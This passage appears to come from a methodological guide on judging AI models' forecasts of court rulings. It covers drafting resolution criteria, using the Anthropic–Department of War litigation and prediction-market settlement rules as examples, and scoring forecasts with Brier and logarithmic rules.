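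Secondary accounts of the ruling disagree about the disposition. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* describes the Court as "reversing a decision of the 4th Circuit". The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* correctly reports that the justices vacated the ruling and sent the case back. The public defender's summary is accurate on the law, but an evaluator who relied on it would record the wrong disposition. The correct one appears in the last paragraph of the opinion and in the Court's formal judgment, *Okello T. Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which orders that the judgment below "is vacated".

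### Two courts and one designation

The litigation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense shows what can go wrong when a question doesn't specify the court. In early 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The company had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March.

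Anthropic mostly won in California. On 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and that the designation violated section 3252 of Title 10, the procurement law at issue in that part of the case. The company lost in Washington, where it had petitioned the District of Columbia Circuit directly under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A panel denied its petitions 2–1 on 25 September.

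"Will a court find the designation unlawful in 2026?" and "Will a court uphold the designation in 2026?" would therefore both resolve "yes". The litigation isn't over, either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full District of Columbia Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse (2026) discussed the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November. Morse argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

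Even the California ruling is hard to sum up in one word. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, and the judge granted each motion in part and denied each in part. Anthropic won at least partly on four of its five claims and lost on the fifth, that the president had exceeded the powers of the office. On one of the claims it won, the judge ruled against nine agencies but in favour of five others, which had not taken final action against the company. She left the exact remedy to a separate order, so a question about a permanent injunction would need that order as its resolution source.

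Both courts had made earlier, provisional rulings. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the government's measures during the case. According to California Insider, she then stayed her order for seven days so that the government could appeal. On 8 April the District of Columbia Circuit refused to pause the designation while it considered the case, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Someone could reasonably have resolved the question "Will the D.C. Circuit rule against Anthropic?" on either 8 April or 25 September.

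The government appealed the preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold in April. MLex (2026) quotes the government's argument that the Washington case might narrow the issues or make the appeal unnecessary. If an evaluator had asked whether the Ninth Circuit would overturn the injunction by July, the answer would have been "no", but only because the court had agreed to wait.

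### Outcomes that break yes-or-no questions

The next table lists nine outcomes that question writers tend to forget, with a real example of each and a rule for handling it.

| Outcome | Example | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Partial win | Judge Lin grants Anthropic's motion on most claims and against most of the agencies that acted | State whether "in part" counts, or name one claim and one defendant |
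| Split verdict | In 2022 a jury convicts Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, on four counts, acquits on four and cannot agree on three | Ask about one count, or about "at least one" |
| Remand | The Supreme Court vacates *Chatrie* and sends it back | Use what happened to the judgment and ignore later proceedings |
| Dismissal without decision | The Supreme Court hears *Labcorp v. Davis* in April 2025, then dismisses it in June as a case it should not have taken | Count it as leaving the lower judgment in place |
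| Mootness | In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the plaintiff drops the suit, and the Supreme Court vacates the judgment below as moot | State whether vacating for mootness counts |
| Settlement | Fox News settles Dominion's defamation suit in April 2023, after the jury has been sworn in | Make settlement an answer of its own, or assign it to "no" |
| Sealed ruling | The District of Columbia Circuit upholds a $350,000 fine on Twitter in July 2023 but releases the opinion only in August | Require a public document by the deadline |
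| Stay | Judge Lin issues an injunction and suspends it for a week | Use the date of the order, even if it is not yet in force |
| Reversal on appeal | In Oracle's copyright suit, a jury sides with Google in 2016, an appeals court with Oracle in 2018 and the Supreme Court with Google in 2021 | State which court's ruling decides the answer |

Mootness can produce a misleading "yes". A question about whether the Court would "reverse or vacate" would count *Acheson Hotels* as a success for the petitioner, the hotel company, although the Court never decided the issue the company had raised. The same thing happens when the Court sends back cases that were waiting for a new precedent. The day after *Chatrie*, it vacated two other rulings on geofence warrants and told the lower courts to reconsider them, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).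 An evaluator who wants to know how the Court will decide an issue needs to specify that in the criteria.

A remand can also leave the challenged decision in force. Judge Lin's order cites a 2026 ruling on Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, in which the District of Columbia Circuit found procedural errors in a government designation and sent it back without vacating it. Hesai had shown that the government broke the rules but remained subject to the designation. That ruling gives a clear answer to "Will the court vacate the designation?" but not to "Will Hesai win?"

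### A drafting procedure

Most of these problems disappear if the evaluator writes each question in a fixed order:

1. Identify the court and the docket number. Lawsuits between the same parties can have almost identical names.
2. Read the order or petition that defines the issues, and choose an event that the court has to decide. Describe it with the court's own verb, such as "grant", "vacate" or "affirm".
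3. Set a deadline, and say whether it applies to the date on the document or the date of publication.
4. Name the resolution source and a fallback. The formal judgment should come first, then the last paragraph of the opinion, then the docket entry.
5. Go through the nine outcomes in the table and assign an answer to each one that could occur.
6. State whether the first ruling or the final judgment decides the answer.

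For most tests, a question about the first ruling is better than one about the final outcome. The District of Columbia Circuit's ruling in September settled a question about the panel's decision, but a question about the final outcome could stay open through a rehearing and then a petition to the Supreme Court. But a model asked about the first ruling gets full credit for predicting a decision that may later be overturned. An evaluator who cares about the final outcome can ask about it separately.

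Here is a bad question that someone might have written on 20 May 2026, the day after the argument in Washington:

> Will Anthropic win its lawsuit against the Pentagon this year?

There were two cases, "win" could mean almost anything, and the question has no resolution source. A repaired version might read:

> In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-1049, will the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit grant Anthropic's petition for review, in whole or in part, in a judgment dated on or before 31 December 2026? The question resolves "yes" if the panel's first judgment on the petition grants any part of it, or sets aside or sends back any part of the designation. It resolves "no" if the court denies or dismisses the petition for any reason, including settlement or mootness, or if no judgment is public by the deadline. Orders on stays and scheduling do not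 count. If the court combines this petition with others, only its decision on No. 26-1049 counts. Later rehearing or review does not change the answer. The source is the court's judgment or, if that is unavailable, the last paragraph of its opinion.

This version resolves "no" on 25 September. The sentence about combined petitions matters because the court combined this case with a second Anthropic petition on 24 June. If the court had granted one petition and denied the other, a question without that sentence would have had two answers.

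The answer to the repaired question would have been "no" if the Pentagon had withdrawn the designation in July and the court had dismissed the case as moot, even though Anthropic would have got what it wanted. The question is about what the court does, so its results should not be reported as a measure of whether the model can predict which side will come out ahead.

Before using the criteria, the evaluator should have two people try them on about twenty old rulings from the same court. If they can't agree on the answers, they won't agree on new rulings either. Applying the same criteria to a larger set of past rulings also gives a base rate for the question as written, which official statistics often don't provide.

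### Who decides the answer

It is safest to have two people apply the criteria to each ruling separately, without seeing the forecasts, and a third settle any disagreement. The evaluator should publish how often the first two agreed, but the raw percentage can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 appeals as reversals. They agree on 6 reversals and on 86 cases that were not reversals, so their agreement rate is 92%. If each had picked 10 cases at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. That score is mediocre, because the readers agreed on only 6 of the 14 cases that at least one of them marked as a reversal.

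Even a small error rate in resolving questions can distort a calibration test. If an event has probability *p* and its outcome is recorded incorrectly at random with probability *e*, the recorded frequency will be *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. With a 5% error rate, events that happen 95% of the time will appear to happen 90.5% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident. The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events. An outcome with a true frequency of 4%, about the rate at which the Supreme Court accepts paid petitions, will appear to happen 8.6% of the time.

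Using the court system's own outcome codes saves work but risks recording the wrong outcome. Clerks enter the codes for administrative purposes, and the Sixth Circuit's labels differ from the Ninth's, as the previous section described. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Where Have All the Trials Gone?* (2004), checked the federal codes against the dockets of a sample of cases and found them an unreliable guide to how the cases had ended. Thomas Vacek and colleagues, in *Litigation Analytics* (2019), took outcomes from the text of the dockets instead. Their software assigned an outcome to each party, which suits a lawsuit in which one defendant settles and another goes to trial.

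Databases compiled by experts are more informative but can also contain errors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the defendant as the prevailing party in a case that it also lists as ongoing. That label fits the panel's ruling but not the final result. The entry gives two different citations for the same opinion. It also reports that the dissenting judge thought Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is probably a mistake, since that view would support the ruling against the company.

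A language model can read thousands of rulings quickly, and Lera and colleagues used one to identify how the cases in their study ended. But a model may rely on a source like the public defender's summary and wrongly record *Chatrie* as a reversal. It may also confuse a refusal to grant a stay with a decision on the merits, or report a claim from a dissent as the court's holding. Using the same model to forecast outcomes and to resolve the questions is riskier still, because if it treats "vacated" as "reversed" in both roles, its mistakes will make its forecasts look better.

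A sensible compromise is to give the model only the official judgment and opinion and require it to quote the sentence that decides the answer. People can then check every case where the model is unsure and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how often the model is confident but wrong.

### Annulment, partial credit and multiple outcomes

Some rulings will still not fit the criteria. The usual remedy is to withdraw the question without an answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, distinguishes two such cases in its published rules. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" if what happened is too unclear to determine, and as "annulled" if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question turned out to be false. If a ruling stayed sealed, the question would be ambiguous. A vacated judgment would be grounds for annulment if the question had assumed that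 the court must either affirm or reverse. Neither kind of question affects a forecaster's score. Good Judgment Open, another platform, can likewise void a question and leave it out of the scores.

Dropping a few flawed questions does little harm unless the flaws are related to the outcomes, as they often are in court cases. Imagine 100 appeals with the outcomes that Sterne Kessler found at the Federal Circuit, 16 judgments vacated and 9 reversed, and a model that gives each appellant a 25% chance of overturning the judgment. The model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 25 of the 100 judgments were vacated or reversed. But if the evaluator never said how to treat a vacated judgment and annuls those 16 questions, only 9 of the remaining 84 appellants succeeded, or 10.7%, and the model appears to overstate their chances by more than a factor of two.

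Announcing the rule in advance removes the unfairness but changes the question to one that interests few people. The model then has to estimate the chance of reversal assuming the court does not vacate, and those estimates should average 10.7%.

Annulment is riskier when it is discretionary, because an evaluator who has seen the forecasts may find more ambiguity in the questions that a favoured model got wrong. Whoever decides on annulments should therefore not know the forecasts, and the published results should include the number of annulled questions and the reason for each. It also helps to calculate the results twice, first counting every annulled question as "yes" and then as "no". In the Federal Circuit example, this would give a success rate between 9% and 25%, a range wide enough to show that the annulments matter more than the model's errors.

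Forecasting platforms can clarify a question while it is open, and human forecasters can then revise their answers. A model that answered only once doesn't get to revise, so an evaluator who clarifies the criteria after collecting forecasts has to ask the model the new version and use the date of its second answer as the forecast date.

Partial credit avoids discarding cases with intermediate outcomes by giving those outcomes a value such as 0.5. It suits a partial win like Anthropic's in California, but the value is arbitrary. Counting claims would give 0.8, since the company won at least partly on four out of five, while counting agencies would give something lower. Partial credit also changes what a forecast means. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of losing completely, a 30% chance of a partial win and a 20% chance of a complete win. The forecast with the best expected Brier score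 is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 35%. That is neither the chance of winning something (50%) nor the chance of winning everything (20%), so an evaluator can't check it against how often an event happened.

Asking about several outcomes at once is usually better. Many Good Judgment Open questions do this, and forecasters divide 100% among the listed answers. For *Chatrie*, the options could have been that the Court would affirm, reverse at least in part, vacate without reversing, or do none of these by the deadline. Nobody would then have to decide afterwards whether vacating counts as reversing. If a model had answered 30%, 40%, 25% and 5%, an evaluator could score the 25% it gave to vacating, and could also add that to the 40% for reversing to get a 65% chance that the judgment would not stand.

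The options must cover every outcome without overlapping, so the criteria need a rule for a judgment that the Court reverses in part and vacates in part. Here, the wording "reverse at least in part" counts it as a reversal. Adding options also leaves fewer cases for each. In a Supreme Court term with about 60 decisions, the Court might dismiss only one or two cases without deciding them, far too few to show whether a model's 5% forecasts for that outcome are calibrated. The evaluator can still include those cases in the overall score, whereas annulling the questions would exclude them.

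## How prediction markets settle contracts on court cases

Evaluators can use prediction markets' existing questions about court cases instead of writing every question themselves. Each question has written rules, a price that serves as a running forecast and, eventually, an answer. An evaluator can score a model against the answer and use the price as a benchmark. However, the exchange's answer may differ from what the court did, and the price may differ from the real chance of the outcome.

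A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two largest are Kalshi, which the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Traders on both bet against each other, not against the exchange.

### From a price to a probability

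Suppose an exchange listed a contract on Corvid's invented appeal that paid $1 if the Eighth Circuit reversed by the end of the year, and the contract traded at 30 cents. A trader who thought reversal was 40% likely would buy it, expecting to get back 40 cents for every 30 spent. A trader who thought it was 20% likely could buy the opposite contract for about 70 cents and expect to get back 80. Trades like these move the price until few people expect a profit from buying either contract, so it is natural to read 30 cents as a 30% chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best stand-in for true probabilities, which nobody can observe.

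Trading fees let a contract's price stay slightly above or below the probability traders assign to the outcome. If a trade costs 1 cent per contract and the contract pays $1, someone who thinks the chance is 30.5% has no reason to correct a price of 30 cents. The same fee matters much more for a contract priced at 2 cents, where an error of 1 cent is half the price.

Thin trading allows larger errors. The last trade may be weeks old, and if the best offer to buy is 22 cents and the best offer to sell is 36, the market is consistent with any probability in between. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that the median Kalshi contract had only 47 trades. Low volume can also make prices less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in the presidential and Senate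 races, but that markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days on Kalshi and had little volume, did worse.

Court contracts can also tie up money for months, which helps keep unlikely outcomes overpriced. Suppose a contract on an improbable ruling costs 5 cents when the true chance is 2%. To profit from the error, a trader must buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and wait. If the ruling takes nine months, the expected profit is 3 cents, and a savings account paying 4% a year would earn nearly as much on the same 95 cents without risk. Few traders will bother unless the exchange pays interest on open positions. Kalshi said that members wanted their money sooner from its election contracts, which could stay open for several months after the winner was known.

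Other traders buy contracts as insurance. An importer who would lose heavily if the Supreme Court upheld a tariff might pay 45 cents for a contract on that outcome while believing its chance was only 40%.

Inside knowledge makes a price more accurate but less useful as a benchmark. A law clerk who had read a draft opinion could push a contract to 90 cents weeks before the ruling, and a model working from the public record would then score worse than the market because the clerk already knew the answer. Kalshi (2025) prohibits trading on material non-public information. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a new federal rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The data may help regulators catch insiders, but an evaluator still won't know which past prices insiders moved.

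### Learning Resources v. Trump

The largest court market of its time concerned President Trump's tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate imports in an emergency, also allowed him to impose sweeping tariffs. On 2 September 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi each opened a market on whether the Court would rule in favour of the tariffs. Traders staked more than $10 million.

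The price barely moved on 19 September, when the government filed its brief, or on 20 October, when the challengers filed theirs. Traders may have already known what the briefs would argue, or they may not have read them.

At the oral argument on 5 November, Solicitor General John Sauer spoke first, for the government, and the price fell by more than half before the challengers' lawyer began. It recovered a little by the end of the day, rose again in early 2026 as weeks passed without a decision, and then dropped back. In February 2026 the Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The table shows the Brier score for each price, treated as a forecast.

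| When | Price of a ruling for the tariffs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025, on Polymarket | About 40 to 50 cents | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Morning of 5 November, before the argument | About 40 cents | 0.16 |
| Lowest point during the argument | 18 cents | 0.03 |
| After the argument | About 25 cents | 0.06 |
| High point in early 2026 | About 35 cents | 0.12 |

The tariff case shows that traders can react to an oral argument within minutes, and this time they moved the price in the right direction, from 40 cents to 25. It doesn't show that the earlier price was a mistake, since even a perfect forecast has to change when the argument brings news, or that the later price was accurate. The chance of a ruling against the tariffs was 60% if 40 cents was right and 75% if 25 cents was right, so the ruling favours the later price by a factor of only 1.25. The thousands of trades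 don't add to this evidence, because they all concern the same outcome.

How a model compares with the market depends on the date of the market price. A model that answered 30% on 4 November would have scored 0.09, which is better than the market that day but worse than the market two days later. An evaluator should use prices from after the argument if the model was given the argument transcript, and earlier prices if it was given only the briefs.

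### What large studies of prices have found

No published study appears to have measured calibration across many court contracts. The nearest evidence comes from other subjects, and the results vary widely among them.

Le analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The method compares each price *p* with *q*, the frequency with which events at that price actually happened, by fitting the equation

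logit(*q*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, *x* / (1 − *x*). If prices are perfectly calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. When *a* is close to 0, a *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a *b* below 1 means that they are too extreme.

Prices of political contracts on Kalshi were too close to 50% at almost every stage. A week before the end, *b* was 1.83 for these contracts, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Prices of weather contracts were too extreme in the last two days. More than a month before the end, prices of sports contracts were too close to 50%, but in the last two days they were close to calibrated.

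Court cases are not one of Le's categories, so an evaluator who wanted to correct the price of 25 cents in *Learning Resources* three months before the ruling would have to borrow another category's slope. At that distance, Le's slope for political contracts is 1.73, which corrects 25 cents to 13%, and the slope for entertainment contracts is 0.96, which gives 26%. (Both figures ignore *a*.) Politics looks like the closer match for a dispute over presidential power, but perhaps not for a celebrity's criminal trial. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise, so applying any of these corrections to court contracts would be unwise until someone has tested them there.

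Calibration can also change as a contract nears expiry. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches and found that prices matched outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near expiry. Court contracts may behave differently, because traders know when a match will finish but seldom know what day a court will rule.

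### Two contracts on one trial

In 2025 Sean Combs, the music producer known as Diddy, stood trial in federal court in New York on five felony charges. Polymarket listed several contracts on the trial, including one on whether the jury would find him guilty of all charges and one on whether he would be convicted of any felony. Accrue's *Diddy guilty of all charges?* reproduces the rules of the first contract, and Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the rules of the second. The table applies both sets of rules to the trial's possible outcomes.

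| Event | "All charges" | "Any felony" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty on every charge | Yes | Yes |
| Guilty on some charges | No | Yes |
| Not guilty on every charge | No | No |
| Mistrial | No | Open until 31 December, in case of a retrial |
| Dismissal of one charge | No | Depends on the other charges |
| Dismissal of the whole case | No | No |
| Successful appeal after a conviction | No effect | No effect |

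On 2 July the jury convicted Combs on two counts of transporting people for prostitution and acquitted him of racketeering conspiracy and two counts of sex trafficking. Under the rules, this verdict made the answer "no" for the "all charges" contract and "yes" for the "any felony" contract. Struct's record of the "any felony" contract ends with "yes" trading at 99.9 cents. Both answers are correct, but an evaluator who reduced the two contracts to "Was Combs found guilty?" would have recorded both a yes and a no for the same question.

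The two contracts could have settled differently even without a mixed verdict, because their rules on mistrials differed. If the jury had failed to agree in July and a second jury had convicted Combs of everything in November, "all charges" would have settled "no", because it covered only the first trial, while "any felony" would have settled "yes". The gap between the two prices therefore isn't exactly the probability of a mixed verdict.

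The contracts also name different legal events. The "all charges" contract depends on the first verdict, but the "any felony" contract depends on the "initial judgment". In a federal criminal case, the jury returns a verdict, and the judge enters a judgment only at sentencing, which for Combs came in October. Before then, his lawyers asked the judge to set the convictions aside, and the judge refused. If the judge had agreed, traders could have disputed whether the July verdict was enough for a "yes".

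The two answers are not independent, since one jury decided both, but researchers can still check a model's two forecasts for consistency before any verdict. A conviction on all five charges would make both answers "yes", so the forecasts are inconsistent if the model gives "all charges" the higher probability.

### How Polymarket decides

Polymarket does not normally decide the answer itself. It uses a system called UMA, in which members of the public propose an answer and others can challenge it. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

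1. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses it.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the contract settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A dispute leads to a second proposal, which is also open to challenge.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, people can submit evidence for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote on the answer, which takes about another 48 hours.

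Settlement takes about two hours without a dispute and four to six days if a dispute goes to a vote. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, voters can choose yes, no, too early, or unknown, which splits the payout equally.

An undisputed answer therefore means that one person risked $750 and nobody objected within two hours. This process is a reasonable check on a jury's verdict, which anyone can understand from the news. It is a much weaker check on a long Supreme Court opinion that vacates one part of a judgment and affirms another, although in a large market many traders will have a reason to read the opinion closely.

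Voters also have some freedom in how they read the rules. Polymarket can publish a clarification while a contract is open if it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. *All Precedents*, Polymarket Guide's unofficial archive of past disputes, describes voters as considering the "spirit" of a question as well as its text, and finds their decisions inconsistent. For example, the rules for a 2025 motor race and for New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed settlement based on credible news reports. Voters accepted such reports for the primary but insisted on official confirmation for the race.

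According to the archive, voters may also settle a contract early when it already trades near 99.8 cents. The price then helps determine the answer. This is harmless when the result really is certain, but an evaluator can't treat such an answer as an independent test of the price.

### How Kalshi decides

According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, Kalshi's staff determine the outcome of a contract, and a committee of its board can issue a binding ruling on disputed outcomes. Traders cannot appeal to an independent body. Kalshi normally settles quickly. In one set of terms for contracts on the level of an index, it promises settlement by the day after expiry unless the outcome is under review, and it treats missing data as a "no".

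If Kalshi considers an outcome impossible to resolve, it can settle the contract at the last traded price. If "yes" last traded at 60 cents, holders of "yes" receive 60 cents per contract and holders of "no" receive 40. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that in March 2026 the exchange extended this power to contracts about a person who dies before the contract expires. Kalshi can then use the last price before the death, or its committee can set a fair value.

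Suppose a criminal defendant dies before the verdict, when a contract on conviction is trading at 60 cents. An evaluator who reads the docket would record "no" because the court will never convict, but under that rule Kalshi's records could show a settlement value of 0.60.

### Partial wins and late publication

A dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl shows what can happen when an event only partly fits a contract. The rapper Cardi B danced in the halftime show without a microphone, and traders disagreed about whether she had performed. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that traders had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on the show's performers and more than $10 million into Polymarket's.

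According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket settled on "yes". Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether the performer had sung, so the exchange settled at the last price and paid 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". A trader who held "yes" complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The agency replied in general terms that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks.

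A partial win could divide the exchanges in the same way. If a judge struck down half of a regulation, Polymarket's voters might call it a win for the challenger while Kalshi paid out at the last price. An evaluator who recorded Kalshi's payout of 0.26 as the outcome would give the market's final price a perfect Brier score of 0, because the two numbers would be identical. A model that had said 60% would score 0.12, although the ruling had not shown that either forecast was better.

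Official sources may also publish late, so Polymarket's rules for some contracts set separate deadlines for the event and for its appearance in an official source. Polymarket Guide describes an earthquake contract that stayed open for up to a week after its deadline to allow time for the official record to be updated, and could then be settled using another credible source. A contract on executive orders allowed only until noon the next day. If the order had not appeared in the Federal Register by then, the contract settled as "no", even if the president had signed it.

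Courts sometimes release an opinion well after deciding a case, as the District of Columbia Circuit did with its sealed ruling on Twitter. Suppose a contract is about whether a court will rule by 31 July, and the court rules on 30 July but publishes the decision on 3 August. The contract would settle as "yes" under the earthquake rule and "no" under the executive order rule. An evaluator can't tell from the contract's title which rule applies.

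### The fight over who regulates the exchanges

A dispute between the CFTC and the states may determine which court contracts exist in future. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract under the CFTC's exclusive authority, while many states regard its sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026, but three other appeals courts have since sided with states. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada, but as of September the decision was on hold while the full court considered a rehearing (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi's En Banc Petition Freezes the Ninth Circuit Ruling for Football Season*). The Sixth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Ohio and Tennessee, holding that sports contracts are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). A divided Fourth Circuit panel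 ruled for Maryland on 18 November (The Defiant, 2026, *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling*). New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide the issue. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three such petitions pending in early November and expects the Court to step in. Utah has charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies, and the CFTC has sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. A win for the states on sports contracts would not automatically ban contracts on court rulings, but it could expose them to similar challenges. It would also threaten most of Kalshi's business, since sport accounted for two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data.

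### Checks before using an answer or a price

Before importing a market's answer, an evaluator should save the full rules and every clarification, then resolve the question from the court's judgment without looking at how the exchange settled it. If the two answers differ, the evaluator needs to find out whether the exchange made a mistake or its rules defined a different question. Predictions of rulings should be scored against the court's judgment. If the test is whether a model can predict the contract as written, the evaluator should apply the contract's rules instead and show them to the model in full.

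The evaluator should also record how each contract settled. A contract settled by an equal split or at the last price doesn't give a yes-or-no outcome, so the evaluator has to determine the answer from the ruling or drop the contract from the calibration test. Dropping these contracts can bias the results, as annulling questions can, and they may not be rare. Of the political contracts on Kalshi that had passed their closing date, 94.1% had a definite yes-or-no answer, the lowest share of Le's six categories.

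Before the test starts, the evaluator should choose a time for recording prices, such as noon on the day the model answers, and use it for every case. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is usually better than the last trade, which may be old. The evaluator should report the amount traded and the gap between those offers beside each price, and set limits for both in advance so that nobody can discard a market after seeing that it beat the model. The evaluator should also exclude prices from after the ruling, even if the contract was still open.

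A market price is best treated as another forecast, scored against the same rulings as the model's. Some researchers instead measure how far a model's answers are from the market's, which gives a result before any court rules. But if the market price implies a 25% chance and the true chance is 13%, this method penalises a model that correctly answers 13%. It also rewards a model that finds the price online and repeats it.

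Even a fair comparison of a model with a market needs many cases. Suppose the true chance is 25% in every case, the market's forecast is always 25% and the model's is always 35%. The model's Brier score will be worse by only 0.01 on average, and luck in individual cases can easily hide that. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 300 unrelated cases, or roughly five terms of Supreme Court decisions, even if an exchange listed a well-traded contract on every one.

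Exchanges tend to list cases that the public wants to bet on, such as a challenge to a president's tariffs or a celebrity's trial. These cases get far more press coverage than an ordinary appeal, and a model can draw on that coverage. A model that predicts these cases as well as the market does may do much worse on a contract dispute that no exchange is likely to list.

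## Collecting forecasts and scoring them

A court case can last for months, and a forecaster's estimate should change as the briefs come in and the judges ask questions. An evaluator therefore has to decide when to ask a model for a forecast and how much weight to give each one. Forecasting tournaments, in which people or models compete on the same questions, have different rules for timing and weighting forecasts, and these rules can determine who wins.

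### Averaging forecasts over time

A US intelligence research agency sponsored a four-year tournament in forecasting world events, in which the Good Judgment Project was the best-known team. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes the scoring. The organisers calculated a Brier score for every day a question was open, averaged those scores for each question, and then averaged across questions. Pooling all the days instead would have given a question open for 240 days eight times the weight of one open for 30.

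Most studies of individual forecasters in forecasting tournaments left out the days before a person's first forecast. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out that this rewards people for waiting, because questions usually get easier as evidence accumulates. They propose scoring a missing forecast as if the person had given every outcome the same probability. They also propose giving later days more weight, because mistakes are a clearer sign of poor forecasting when better evidence was available.

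The next table applies five rules to an invented Supreme Court case that the petitioner wins 240 days after the Court agrees to hear it. The last brief arrives on day 120, and the argument is on day 150. Model A gives the petitioner a 60% chance of winning throughout. Model B forecasts 45% at first, 70% after the briefs and 90% after the argument. Model C makes no forecast until after the argument, when it forecasts 80%.

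| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the days with a forecast | 0.160 | 0.166 | **0.040** |
| Average over all days, with 50% for a missing forecast | **0.160** | 0.166 | 0.171 |
| The same, but each day's weight is its number, from 1 to 240 | 0.160 | **0.095** | 0.122 |
| Equal weight for each of the three stages, with 50% for a missing forecast | 0.160 | **0.134** | 0.180 |
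| After the argument only | 0.160 | **0.010** | 0.040 |

Each model has the best score under at least one rule. Model C scores best under the first rule only because it skipped the hard part. Schuler and colleagues compared such rules on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the real tournament and also found that the choice of rule matters. Earlier research had found that training in probability and working in teams improve forecasts, but under the rule Schuler and colleagues prefer, perhaps neither does.

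For court cases, it is best to report a separate score for each stage. If the evaluator needs a single number, weighting stages equally is better than weighting days equally, because a slow court would otherwise make the earliest or latest forecasts count for more.

### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus, the forecasting platform, uses the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened:

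log score = ln(*p*)

The best possible log score is 0, and a forecast of 80% for the correct outcome scores −0.22. Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus prefers it because it is more sensitive to very high and very low probabilities. If the Supreme Court grants a petition to which one model gave a 1% chance and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% for an outcome that occurs would score minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

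Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains two scores based on this one. The baseline score compares a forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes. With *M* possible outcomes, it is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + ln(*p*) / ln(*M*))

On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% scores +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. The 50% baseline is too easy to beat on many court questions. For example, a model that forecasts the 4.3% base rate for every paid Supreme Court petition scores about +74 on average. Evaluators should use the base rate as the baseline instead.

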